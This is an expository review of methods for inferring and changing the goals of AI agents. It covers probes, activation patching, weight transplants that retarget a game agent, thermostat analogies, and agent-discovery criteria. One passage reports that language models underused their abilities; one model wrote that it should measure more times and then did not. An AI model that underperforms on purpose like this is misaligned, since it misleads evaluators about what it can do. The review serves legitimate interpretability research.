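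In a harder test, Chen and colleagues tried to predict from the robot's internal state which task it would carry out, rather than which one it had been told to do. They took 45 runs in which an altered instruction had led π0.5 to carry out some other task from LIBERO-Goal. For each run, they kept the scene fixed, computed the internal state that each of the ten training instructions would produce, and ranked the instructions by how similar these states were to the state under the altered instruction. The instruction for the task that the robot carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 runs, compared with 4.5 expected by chance and 22 when the instructions were ranked by wording alone. The state therefore contains information about the coming mistake that isn't obvious from the words.

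A probe's failure, like its success, is easy to misread. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, one square at a time. On 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly and a small neural network classified 75.7%, so a researcher with only the linear probe would have badly underestimated what the model encoded. The neural network's predicted goal location was, on average, less than two squares off, even in the largest mazes. Its overall accuracy dropped from 75% just before the model's written reasoning to 60% just after it, while the accuracy of decoding the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. One interpretation is that the model turns information about the maze into a decision about the next step. If so, a probe applied only after the reasoning might miss a target that the model had already used to choose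 its move.

### Replacing the state that the movement module reads

Chen and colleagues also intervened on the state itself. In π0.5, the vision-language part turns the images and instruction into a large set of numbers, the state, which the movement module uses whenever it plans. GR00T N1.7 has a similar interface. The researchers kept the robot's original scene and instruction but replaced this state at every planning step with one from another task.

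Suppose the robot is in a scene whose usual task is to pick up the ketchup, and its instruction requests the ketchup. The replacement state comes from the first camera images of the milk task, together with the request for milk. There is also milk on the table in front of the robot, so the arm could go to it. The researchers tested all 50 such pairings in LIBERO-Object, with four runs each:

| Result | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
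|---|---|---|
| Arm ended nearer the other task's object | 109 of 200 runs | 121 of 200 runs |
| The same, with the state left alone | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Completed the original task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| The same, with the state left alone | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Completed the other task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Pairings in which all four runs ended nearer the other object | 25 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
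| Pairings in which none did | 21 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

The state clearly influences where the arm goes. No run completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the replacement state was a snapshot. As the arm moved, the state still showed the first moment of a different scene, so the policy couldn't use it to correct the arm's reach or detect that the arm had reached the object. Runs within a pairing nearly always gave the same result, so the experiment is closer to 50 independent cases than to 200.

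A disrupted arm would also end nearer the other object some of the time. The controls don't show how often, because they kept a live and correct state. Freezing the original task's own first images would have been a better comparison. Still, the arm shifted further towards the other object than in the matched control in all 50 pairings, which is evidence of a real pull. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of similar transfers between tasks, adds a control for disruption. Injecting a random change of the same size redirected the policy no better than chance, and made a physical robot's arm move incoherently. Activations from a real task produced paths closer to that task's own. The effect of such transfers therefore seems to depend on what the injected state contains, not just on the disturbance.

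But the replacement state also contained a picture of the other scene, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. The picture alone may even explain the result. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) cites a result from *Not All Features Are Created Equal* in which policies with an empty instruction behaved almost normally once they received the right visual activations.

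The behavioural tests suggest that the picture caused most of the effect here too. The state depends only on the images and the instruction, so replacing it with one computed from the *current* images and a request for milk would be the same as simply asking for milk. When Jiang and colleagues changed only the request, GR00T N1.7 almost never went for the newly requested object. When the replacement state also included the other scene's picture, the arm ended nearer the other object in about 60% of cases. These measures differ, and the frozen images complicate the comparison, but the gap is very large. A tester could settle the matter by using states that combine each scene's images with each request.

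In one experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the scene fixed and replaced only the last layer of π0.5's state with the version for each of LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions. The planned movement shifted more towards the movement demonstrated for the substituted task than towards those for other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.18 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions). Only the instruction differed, so the words do affect the choice of movement. But the experiment covered a single planning step, and the robot never carried out the plan.

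In the other experiment, they used recordings from their UR5e robot arm and swapped either the instruction or the images within the state. Swapping the instruction redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and swapping the images did so in about a fifth. Unlike the robots in most of LIBERO, this one had needed the instruction during training to choose its object. The proportions were similar for all three policies tested, although the two retrained on several layouts handled objects in new positions far better than the one trained on a single layout. An instruction can therefore control the planned movement even when the robot doesn't reach the right object.

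### Patching one layer at a time

Replacing the whole state shows that the target is somewhere in it. To narrow down the location, researchers use activation patching, which copies the activations at one place in the network from one run into another. A typical experiment begins with a clean run and a run with a corrupted input, then restores the clean activations at layer ℓ of the corrupted run:

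effect(ℓ) = M(corrupted run with layer ℓ restored) − M(corrupted run)

M is any score of the output. A large effect means that the layer carries information that matters to the score.

Each measurement needs another run of the network, so there is a popular shortcut called attribution patching. It estimates the effect from the slope of M at the corrupted activations:

effect(ℓ) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M

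This shortcut works if M changes roughly in proportion to the activations. It fails if a layer's signal matters only above some threshold and the corrupted input leaves the signal far below it. The slope there is zero, so the shortcut predicts no effect, although restoring the full signal would change the movement.

Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to the movement modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks. They corrupted the instructions by substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the text. According to the shortcut, reversing directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming absent objects had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it had barely more than substituting synonyms. This agrees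 with the behavioural finding that random nouns do far less damage than random sentences.

The shortcut was reliable in only one of the models. Its estimates correlated strongly with the results of true activation patching in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946), but not detectably in π0.5 (r = 0.089). In several layers of π0.5, it estimated that reversed directions had almost no effect when the true effect was large. Its results on where π0.5 processes language therefore need to be confirmed by true patching, which the researchers ran only on selected layers.

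Wulff and Cangelosi's M is the error in the predicted movement compared with the original demonstration. If "left" becomes "right" in the instruction, an obedient policy should move differently and its error should rise, but a confused policy's error would rise too. The study therefore locates sensitivity to language but can't show that the policy follows the goal, as they acknowledge. They suggest comparing the predicted movement with the one the reversed instruction calls for, or letting the robot carry out the instruction.

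Arghal and colleagues used a score that comes closer to the target. They made pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, and kept only pairs in which the best moves didn't overlap and GPT-OSS-20B chose a best move in both. A successful patch should make the model choose the other maze's move. They patched the whole text of the maze, only the altered squares, or the tokens just before or just after the model's reasoning. At each site they tried layers 7, 15 and 23 separately, then all layers at once.

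Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers changed it whenever the patch covered the maze's text or the token immediately before the answer. In another 144 patches, which should not have changed the best move, the model's move stayed the same every time, so patching in itself didn't disrupt the model.

The 456 failures include the places where probes had located the goal, so being able to read the goal at a layer doesn't mean it can be changed there. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers. The model can also use other copies of the information. After a patch to one layer of the maze's text, the earlier layers still encode the old maze, and after a patch that follows the reasoning, the written reasoning is still available and may already include the move.

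The successes from replacing all layers do not locate the target. Replacing every layer of the maze's text amounts to giving the model the other maze, and replacing every layer just before the answer nearly amounts to giving it the other answer. A better search would patch growing groups of neighbouring layers until the move changes. It would also separate mazes with a moved goal from those with a moved agent, because moving the agent calls for a new action without changing the target. Finally, it would let the model continue moving so that researchers can see which square it finally reaches.

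### Trying to retarget a small game-playing agent

The most ambitious use of internal evidence is to find an agent's goal and replace it. If an agent could plan towards whatever target some part of it specified, changing that part would redirect the planning, much as rewriting the register redirects the vase robot. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to do this with an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent has about 5 million parameters and learned over a billion steps to gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters.

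The experimenters began by training linear probes to read possible current goals from the agent's activations. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's raw input. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make the sensible next goal obvious, so an observer could guess it without looking at the activations. The same comparison would have been useful for evaluating Jiang and colleagues' probes. When the experimenters used their probes' directions to push the activations towards a different goal, the agent did not pursue it.

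They then looked for goals in the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows only, while penalizing large changes to the weights. They then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to earn about as much of the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

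This looks like retargetability by Flint's standard, because a small physical change gives the system a different target. But finding the right change took 50 million steps of training for each goal, whereas anyone who knows the code can rewrite the vase robot's register. The transplants also don't prove that the original agent stored goals in those weights, since the extra training may have written something new there. Different goals seemed to have their own sets of weights, with no shared part that someone could redirect to an arbitrary target.

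*Searching for Goals* interprets this as evidence that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes and no general, goal-directed reasoning that can be applied to new goals. On this view, the new weights strengthen existing habits, such as attacking a nearby cow. That seems plausible, but failed probes and failed steering are weak evidence that a goal is absent, because it could take a form that linear methods miss. The result may also be specific to this agent. The paper cites Mini and colleagues (2023), who changed a maze-solving agent's behaviour by altering an internal feature that was imperfectly correlated with the true goal.

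A behavioural test could help separate habit from planning in the Craftax agent. The tester would transplant the cow-hunting weights and put the only cows across water, so the agent would have to gather stone and build a bridge to reach them. An agent that planned towards cows would have a reason to start on the bridge, while one with a stronger habit of attacking nearby cows would have no particular reason to do so.

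## Telling a change of goal from a change of belief, ability or circumstance

An agent's goal can change without affecting the outcome, and the outcome can change for other reasons. A delivery robot may stop reaching the laboratory because its map is out of date, it can't climb a new ramp, or someone has locked the door. We can't distinguish these causes from a new goal using only a record of where the robot's runs ended.

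### Three ways to get a room at 23 degrees

A thermostat runs the heater while its sensor reads below the dial setting and stops it when the reading reaches that setting. Let s be the setting, T the room temperature and e the sensor's error, so that the sensor reads T + e. The room settles where T + e = s, which means that

T = s − e

With the dial at 20 and an accurate sensor, the room settles at 20 degrees. Turning the dial to 23 makes it settle at 23. If the dial stays at 20 but the sensor reads 3 degrees low (e = −3), the room also settles at 23. A stronger heater warms the room faster, but it changes neither the dial setting s nor the sensor error e, so the room still settles at 20.

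The weather can move the temperature too:

| What happens | Dial | Sensor reading | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Someone turns the dial up | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| The sensor reads 3 degrees low | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| Someone installs a stronger heater | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The heater is too weak for a cold night | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Sunshine heats the room | 20 | 23 | 23 |

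Loosely speaking, the dial sets the goal, the faulty sensor gives the thermostat a false belief, the weak heater limits its ability and the sunshine is a circumstance. Three of these produce the same room temperature.

Goal sensitivity can't distinguish the thermostat's dial from its sensor. If a tester treats the sensor's error as a candidate goal input, with a target of 20 degrees when there is no error and 23 degrees when the error is −3, the room reaches the predicted temperature every time, so the sensor scores a perfect 1, as the dial does.

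### Is the goal at the last point where a change retargets the system?

In an online discussion of retargetability, a commenter pointed out that changing a thermostat's dial or sensor, which are upstream of its decision, can retarget it, while changing the heating element, which is downstream, can't. The commenter wondered whether an agent's goal is located at the last point in the causal chain where a change alters the target.

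The thermostat subtracts the reading from the setting, and a switch runs the heater while the difference is above zero. With the setting at 20, adding 3 to the difference makes the room settle at 23. Lowering the switch's threshold from 0 to −3 has the same effect, because the heater then runs until the reading is 3 degrees above the setting. Only the heater comes after the switch, and its power doesn't affect the target, so the switch's threshold is the last point where a change can alter the target.

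The last point in the chain is a poor place to look for the goal. By then the thermostat has combined the setting and the reading into a single number, so the rule can't tell a new goal from a false belief. The chain is also a loop, since the heater warms the room and the room warms the sensor, so "last" has no definite meaning until someone decides where to cut the loop. For example, a candle under the sensor acts downstream of the heater but upstream of the switch, and it leaves the room colder than 20 degrees.

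The commenter's observation is more useful for ruling out explanations. If changing an agent's motors alters the outcome, the change probably affected the agent's ability.

### Checking the reading

A tester can tell a turned dial from a faulty sensor by comparing an independent thermometer with the thermostat's own reading. If someone turned the dial, both show 23. If the sensor is faulty, the thermometer shows 23 but the thermostat reads 20. If the thermostat's reading is hidden, the tester can install an accurate sensor instead. The room then returns to 20 if the old sensor was at fault and stays at 23 if someone had turned the dial.

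*To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes a related experiment from psychology, the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it and watches whether the person cancels the disturbance. If the person doesn't, the experimenter guesses again. The test comes from perceptual control theory, which holds that people control what they perceive. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone in a shower who turns the hot-water handle until the temperature they feel matches the one they intend.

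To show whether the thermostat controls the room temperature or the sensor reading, a disturbance must affect the two differently. Opening a window cools both the room and the sensor, and the thermostat restores both, so the result doesn't show which of them it controls. Holding a warm hand against the sensor raises the reading but not the room temperature. The thermostat then keeps the heater off until the reading falls back to 20, even though this leaves the room too cold, which shows that it controls the reading.

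One could conclude that the thermostat's target was always a reading of 20, and that the faulty sensor never changed it. This seems right for a thermostat, because it can't treat the reading as evidence of anything else. A more capable agent might, and the tester can check by giving it a second thermometer and a way to recalibrate the first. If the agent aims at a room temperature of 20, it will use them to correct its mistake, but if it aims at a reading of 20, it will leave the room at 23, at least until someone replaces the sensor.

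### Would the agent adapt if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

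Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves in its chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Kenton and colleagues pair each *object-level variable*, which takes a value in a single run, with a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that value comes about:

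| Object-level variable | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| D, the direction that the mouse chooses | the mouse's decision rule |
| X, the square that it reaches | p, which describes the ice |
| U, whether it gets the cheese | q, which describes where the cheese tends to be |

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Lowering q to 0.1 swaps these probabilities, and so does lowering p to 0.25, which makes the mouse usually slide the wrong way. In either case, a mouse that knows about the change should start choosing left. Its decision rule changes even though its goal is still to get the cheese.

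Carrying the mouse to the left square in one run is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no chance to adapt to it. Changing the ice in every run, so that the mouse can learn about it, is a mechanism intervention. The discovery procedure uses both kinds:

1. Find the causal arrows. Hold every variable fixed except one, V, then vary one of the others, W. If V changes, draw an arrow from W to V. The mouse example has six variables, so there are thirty ordered pairs to check.
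2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, cut the effects of W on the variables directly downstream. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake.
3. Restore those effects and cut the effects of V instead. If the response disappears, V was adapting because of its consequences.
4. Call an arrow that passes both checks "terminal". V is then a decision, and W is a utility, meaning something that the agent pursues for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

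In the mouse example, handing out cheese regardless of position cuts the effect of X on U. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so reaching a particular square was only a means of getting the cheese. The mouse does respond to changes in q, and U has no further effects that could explain this response. The mouse stops responding to q if its choice no longer affects its position. The procedure therefore identifies the mouse's choice, D, as the decision and getting the cheese as the target.

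Changing ordinary inputs can't always show whether an agent adapts to the consequences of its actions. A mouse with a fixed habit of running towards the smell of cheese would follow the cheese to a new square and pass a cue-conflict test. But on ice that reverses its steps, it would keep running towards the smell and sliding away, while a mouse that adapts to consequences would learn to run the other way. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues find redirectability insufficient for picking out decisions, because intervening on almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes.

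Mechanism interventions can also reveal a target that a diagram of ordinary variables leaves out. One proposed design rewards a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender should gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model may be learned from past click data. If so, a change in how people's opinions respond to content would change the data, then the predictions and finally the recommender's policy. By their criterion, the recommender could then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

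The procedure is demanding. Kenton and colleagues prove that it gives the correct result if, among other things:

- the tester can set every mechanism as needed, and the agent can learn of each change;
- the agent responds optimally in every case and always breaks ties in the same way;
- no two agents share a utility. A human and a robot working towards the same end would come out as a single agent.

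The answer also depends on which variables the tester includes. If the variables don't include the cheese, the mouse's position counts as the utility. Similarly, a delivery robot may seem to pursue rooms for their own sake if the variables don't include whether the recipient gets the parcel.

A finished thermostat fails the criterion because it would still switch on a heater that had been rewired to cool, making a cold room colder. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which can't adapt once training ends. Applying the criterion to such a policy would mean retraining it for each change to the world, and the result would reflect the training process as much as the policy.

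An agent that reads instructions may be easier to test, because a tester can tell it that the "left" and "right" commands now do the opposite. If it doesn't adapt, it may be insensitive to consequences or may not have understood the message. Before it acts, the tester can ask it where "left" will take it, which helps distinguish these two explanations.

### Is the agent unable, or not using its ability?

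Low success on a request may mean only that the task is hard. The goal-directedness ratio of Everitt and colleagues, from the discussion of crossed tests, allows for this:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_capable is the average return the agent would get if it fully used its skills. The tester estimates it by testing those skills separately. A ratio above 1 means the tests underestimated those skills.

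In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The model can take any number of measurements. In a separate task, it only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower. Each simulation adds errors from the separate task to the true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and records their true combined height. The average of these combined heights is R_capable.

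With four blocks, the tallest two measure 17 cm together on average, and a random pair measures 15 cm. Suppose the simulation gives 16.9 cm but the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is

(16.5 − 15) / (16.9 − 15) ≈ 0.79

The towers are 0.5 cm short of perfect. The model's limited measuring skill explains 0.1 cm of this, and its failure to use the skill it has explains the other 0.4 cm.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full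 scores.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the ratio reflects something fairly stable about each model. The ratio also differed from plain performance. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified arrangement of blocks but no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its ratio was lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its skills allowed. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

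A low ratio could have other causes. Longer conversations might make a model worse at everything, so the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, which suggests length was not the main problem. Models could also fail to understand how the subtasks fit together, but judging by the logs, nearly all of them understood. A competing goal is harder to rule out. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model that balances accuracy against brevity would stop measuring early.

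For a goal-conditioned agent, the tester can calculate the ratio separately for each goal. Suppose a robot reaches the attic and the kitchen each in 40% of the runs that request them, and random driving almost never reaches either. If its skills would let it reach the attic in 42% of runs and the kitchen in 98%, the ratios are about 0.95 and 0.41. Trouble with the stairs explains most of its failures to reach the attic. Most of its failures to reach the kitchen must have another cause, perhaps a competing target or a faulty map.

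### Is the agent mistaken?

A commenter on Daniel Filan's post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a single button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings and presses the button regularly, so someone who looked only at outcomes would conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. The commenter proposes judging her choice across all the worlds in which she might have received such evidence. This requires deciding how likely each of those worlds is, and Alice's own assumptions about that may be hard to discover.

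Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its world model. They assume that the agent maximizes a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Among ordinary patients, A helps 40% and B helps 60%. Of these patients, 40% have blood pressure in a particular category, and in that group A helps 50% and B helps 100%.

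Now a second drug puts every patient's blood pressure in that category. The data show how the 40% who were already there respond, but not how the other 60% would. A might therefore help anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients, and B anywhere from 40% to 100%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the ordinary data. In one, A helps 20% and B helps 80%, so the system should choose B. In the other, A helps 80% and B helps 40%, so it should choose A.

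A system that has been choosing B may switch to A for patients on the second drug even though its goal and beliefs have not changed. It may already have held a belief that made no difference to its choices until this new condition. A tester who sees the switch could therefore be wrong to conclude that the system no longer aims at recovery.

The tester can rule out a choice only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another choice. If 90% of ordinary patients had been in the blood-pressure category, with the same success rates within it, the overall success rate would have been between 45% and 55% for A and between 90% and 100% for B. A competent system that aimed at recovery would have to choose B, so choosing A would be evidence against that goal. Tests of a goal are therefore more informative in conditions close to those the agent already knows.

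Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the agent in additional environments, with some relevant variables held fixed, can narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns that part of the world has changed and nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out any choice. The same holds if the agent pursues a private measure of success with no known relation to the observed one. A partial relation helps somewhat. In the medical example, B's worst possible result is 40 percentage points below A's best. If the system's own measure of health agrees with at least 90% of the healthy results on the official measure, that gap could be as large as 64 points.

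Because behaviour alone leaves several explanations open, Arghal and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with maze maps decoded from its activations. For each step, they marked the most likely squares for the agent and the goal on the decoded map, then worked out the best moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

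There are several reasons to be cautious about that figure:

- An unrelated map would also match some wrong moves by luck. There are only four possible moves, and in an open maze two of them are often equally good. Decoded maps swapped between mazes would give a baseline.
- The average hides a wide range, from 88.4% in mazes with few walls to 37.4% in the densest ones, where the model made the most mistakes.
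- The probe was poor at finding walls. On a map with missing walls, heading straight for the goal looks right. A model that represents a wall but fails to plan around it would then seem not to know about it.

The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the real maze did. Averaged over the five maze sizes, 82.5% of moves were right on the decoded map and about 87% in the real maze. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, about 61% to 100% were right in the real maze, depending on the kind of maze. The model evidently used information that the probe missed, so the map is at best an approximation of what the model believed.

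Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for blur in the decoded maps by considering the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then accounted for more of the moves than the real maze did. But adding positions gives every move more chances to count as right, so a fair comparison would allow the same number of alternative positions around the true ones.

Correcting the suspected misreading would be a more convincing test. If the model walks towards a dead end, a tester could list the coordinates of the nearby walls in words and run the same position again. Wrong moves that disappear probably came from misreading the maze, while those that remain point to poor planning or a different target.

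### When something else secures the outcome

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* bases its main argument on cases where help is available but never needed. In philosophy, a Frankfurt case is a story about someone who acts freely but could not have done otherwise. In the paper's version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. Many people still hold her responsible.

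Filan applies the idea to the board game Go. A good player is trying to win, while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind them, ready to take over if they play badly or vanish. Under some definitions, a system optimizes for a result if that result would be less likely without the system. Removing this player would make their side less likely to lose, since Shin plays better, so those definitions would count the player as optimizing for a loss even though they are trying to win.

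A backup can distort a test of goal sensitivity in the same way. Suppose a porter follows the delivery robot and moves every parcel to the kitchen, wherever the robot left it. If the tester scores the parcel's final location, the robot will score zero for goal sensitivity even if it drove to the requested room every time. A porter who reads the request and corrects the robot's mistakes has the opposite effect, because even a robot that drives at random will score 1.

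Two control robots can show whether the porter is determining the score. A robot known to follow requests will also score zero if every parcel ends up in the kitchen, and a robot that drives at random will also score 1 if the porter corrects every delivery. The tester can then remove the porter, or record where the robot leaves the parcel before the porter touches it. Recording is a reasonable substitute for removal only if the porter's presence doesn't affect the robot's driving.

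Whether an action counts as a failure to optimize for a goal depends partly on what the agent knows. A commenter on Filan's post objects that a player who wanted their side to win should let Shin play, so continuing is a failure to optimize for that goal. But the player doesn't know that Shin is there. Telling the player would separate two goals that had led to the same moves, because someone who only wants their side to win would then have a reason to give up the seat, while someone who wants to win the game personally would have a reason to stay.

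Learning about the porter affects the robot in the same way as cutting the link between its decision and the outcome in Kenton and colleagues' procedure. If every parcel will reach the kitchen whatever the robot does, a robot that cares only about where parcels end up has no reason to prefer one route to another, or to move at all. Its driving may no longer depend on the request, even though its goal still does. The tester should therefore remove the porter, tell the robot that its deliveries affect the outcome again, and repeat the requests.
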